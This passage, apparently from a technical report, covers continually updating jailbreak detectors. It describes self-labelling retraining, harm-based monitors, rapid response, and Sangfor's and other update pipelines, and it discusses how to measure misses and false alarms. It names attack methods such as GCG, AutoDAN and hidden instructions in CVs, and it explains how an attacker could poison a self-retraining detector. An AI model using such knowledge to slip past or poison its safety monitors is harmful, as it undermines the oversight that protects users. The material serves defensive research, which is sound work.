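Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 1,000 are attacks. The fixed detector misses 40 attacks and the retrained one misses 3. Each detector raises about 999 false alarms, or 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless queries. Retraining prevents most of the misses, but about half of the alarms are still false.

The false positive rate is uncertain because a rate of 0.1% in a test with fewer than 20,000 harmless queries means fewer than 20 false alarms. An operator also has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives, so the rate in use may differ from the rate in the test.

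Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly, and each retraining prepared it for the next small change. The way the team built the dataset probably helped too, because only 76 texts supply 3,000 of the attacks, each appearing about 40 times on average with different requests. Once the detector has recognised one of these texts, it can learn the wording and catch it for the rest of the year.

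The method also needs a detector that is good to begin with. When the team used TinyLlama, a smaller model, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1% after retraining on human labels. After retraining on its own labels it caught only 94.6%, hardly better than the 93.5% it caught with no retraining. When the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling seemed to do worse than no retraining, at 97.5% against 98.0%. That difference is too small to rely on, because the team ran this test only once and the results with no retraining varied by about two points from run to run.

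### Why self-labelling fails on a new kind of attack

A detector will probably label an attack harmless if its training data contained nothing similar. With self-labelling, the next detector trains on that attack as an example of a harmless query, so retraining can reinforce the mistake. Retraining more often doesn't help, because the wrong label comes from the detector itself.

Piet and colleagues tested their detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful answer and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

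The team's second monitor tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It skips any prompt whose answer looks harmless. For the rest, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, and the monitor attaches ten other requests to it, each for a different type of harm. If the new answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classes the prompt as a jailbreak. Counting types rules out prompts that work for only one request, since a model that keeps answering the original request will produce the same type of harm every time.

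The second monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. It needs no training, so its performance did not decline over the ten months. But it can classify a prompt only after the model has answered, so it is better at discovering an attack than at stopping its first use.

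At that false positive rate, a million queries would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor is therefore more useful for finding suspicious prompts for people to check than for labelling training data automatically. The team's results support this. When the team let the monitor label everything the first detector had passed, the share of attacks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. In the million queries, this would mean catching one more attack and raising about 1,000 more false alarms. The extra monitor is worth using only if new kinds of attack appear.

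The weekly results may not hold for today's attacks. The data are from 2023 and cover only human-written, single-message attacks that work with many different requests. Researchers can't extend the dataset from its main source, JailbreakChat, because nobody maintains it any longer. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could send many prompts that the detector wrongly passes, to train the next version to pass them too. Sangfor keeps a person in its process partly to prevent such poisoning, and Uber limits how many examples can come from one source.

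### Learning from a few examples

When someone reports a new attack, the developer may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether one example is enough to update a defence. They gave defences one successful example of each of up to six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example with different harmful requests. The best of the five methods used these variants to retrain a detector that checks inputs. It reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like the examples and more than 15 on altered versions, such as a request disguised in a different code.

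Most of the benefit came from the variants. The average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12% when the detector was retrained without the variants and about 1.3% when it was retrained with them. Pattern-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same examples also did well against attacks like the example, but much worse against the altered versions. This supports using such rules to block a new attack at first and retraining the detector afterwards.

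This test was static because the team chose the altered versions beforehand. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response suits attacks that do limited harm each time. If one answer could cause a disaster, a repair the next day is too late. The developer also has to notice the attack first, which the team assumed would happen.

Later systems try to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that flags prompts unlike its training data and then updates itself on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Meta's detector LlamaGuard. An update step is one small adjustment to the detector, so the count doesn't measure how long the detector takes to collect enough examples.

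AdaptiveGuard can respond only to prompts that look unusual. Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, two of which were types of misinformation written in ordinary language. It flagged neither type, so it never adapted to them. This is a real gap, but the test was not quite fair, because Yang and colleagues designed the system for jailbreaks and these threats were new harmful subjects.

Sangfor's system starts when staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, other checks remove bad ones, and the system retrains the detector, giving more weight to cases the current version gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed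 twice to learn the other, an attack in a language with little training data, before staff took over. The models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so automation may be slowest to help the users whom benchmarks already neglect. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) gets new material by searching for newly published jailbreak research and by saving prompts that its input detector missed but its output detector caught. The saved prompts cannot include attacks that both detectors miss, which are the ones the developer most needs to find. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its detector continuously against a program that generates new attacks, rather than waiting for reports. The detector caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, but this figure does not account for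 false alarms.

### How to judge an update

Suppose the recruiting firm receives a report of a new hidden instruction that gets past its CV detector. The firm tries blocking the exact phrase, then retrains the detector on variants of the instruction. This example is invented.

| Test | Current detector | With the phrase blocked | Retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The reported attack | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked |
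| 200 variants kept out of training: missed | 160 | 155 | 20 |
| 200 older attacks: missed | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| 1,000 harmless CVs: wrongly flagged | 30 | 30 | 36 |

Both updates stop the reported attack, so testing on that attack alone doesn't show how they differ. The phrase block stops very few of the variants. The retrained detector stops most of them but misses 14 more of the older attacks than it did before. The firm could use the phrase block immediately and add more old examples to the training data before releasing the retrained detector.

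Reported repair times depend on when a company starts counting. OpenAI counted its one business day from CAISI's report, and Sangfor counts its 16 to 24 hours from when staff start confirming a threat. Neither figure includes the time the weakness existed before anyone noticed it. Sangfor's automatic search for new harmful subjects alerts staff only after it finds a group of at least 30 similar conversations, so a rare attack could go unnoticed for much longer than the repair takes. Companies should report both the time to notice and the time to repair, and say whether the repair was a temporary block or a lasting change.

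Variants are a better test when the language model that writes them is not the one that wrote the training examples. Sangfor also tested its detector on three published jailbreak methods that were not used in training. The detector's F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms, were between 92 and 97 out of 100. The updated detector also needs an adaptive test.

Old failures can return when a developer trains only on new examples. Sangfor avoids this by retraining from the base model on everything it has kept from earlier rounds. It releases an update only if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The rule compares each version only with the one before, so in principle a detector could lose 5 points in every round, or 30 points over six rounds. That didn't happen. After six rounds, scores had improved on five of six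 general safety benchmarks and fallen by only 0.24 points on the sixth. Also comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent small losses from adding up.

The main problem an update needs to fix can be wrongly refused requests. Sangfor's original detector caught 97.4% of attacks that used a new role-play jailbreak, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. The update barely changed the detection rate, which rose to 97.7%, but it cut the share of harmless role-play blocked to 1.7%. Measuring only missed attacks would have shown almost no improvement.

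An update can also make a defence block more legitimate messages. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of permitted ones, the share of unwanted messages that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0% on their benchmark, but the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. If those rates held for a million messages, 1,000 of them unwanted, the addition would stop 27 more unwanted messages and block about 46,000 more legitimate ones.

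Detecting a small change in the false positive rate takes a large test. The recruiting firm's rise from 30 to 36 wrongly flagged CVs could easily be chance. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless inputs, a developer needs to test about 3,000 of them with no false alarms. Harmless inputs are usually easy to collect, so a company has little excuse for testing an update on thousands of attacks but only a few hundred ordinary requests.
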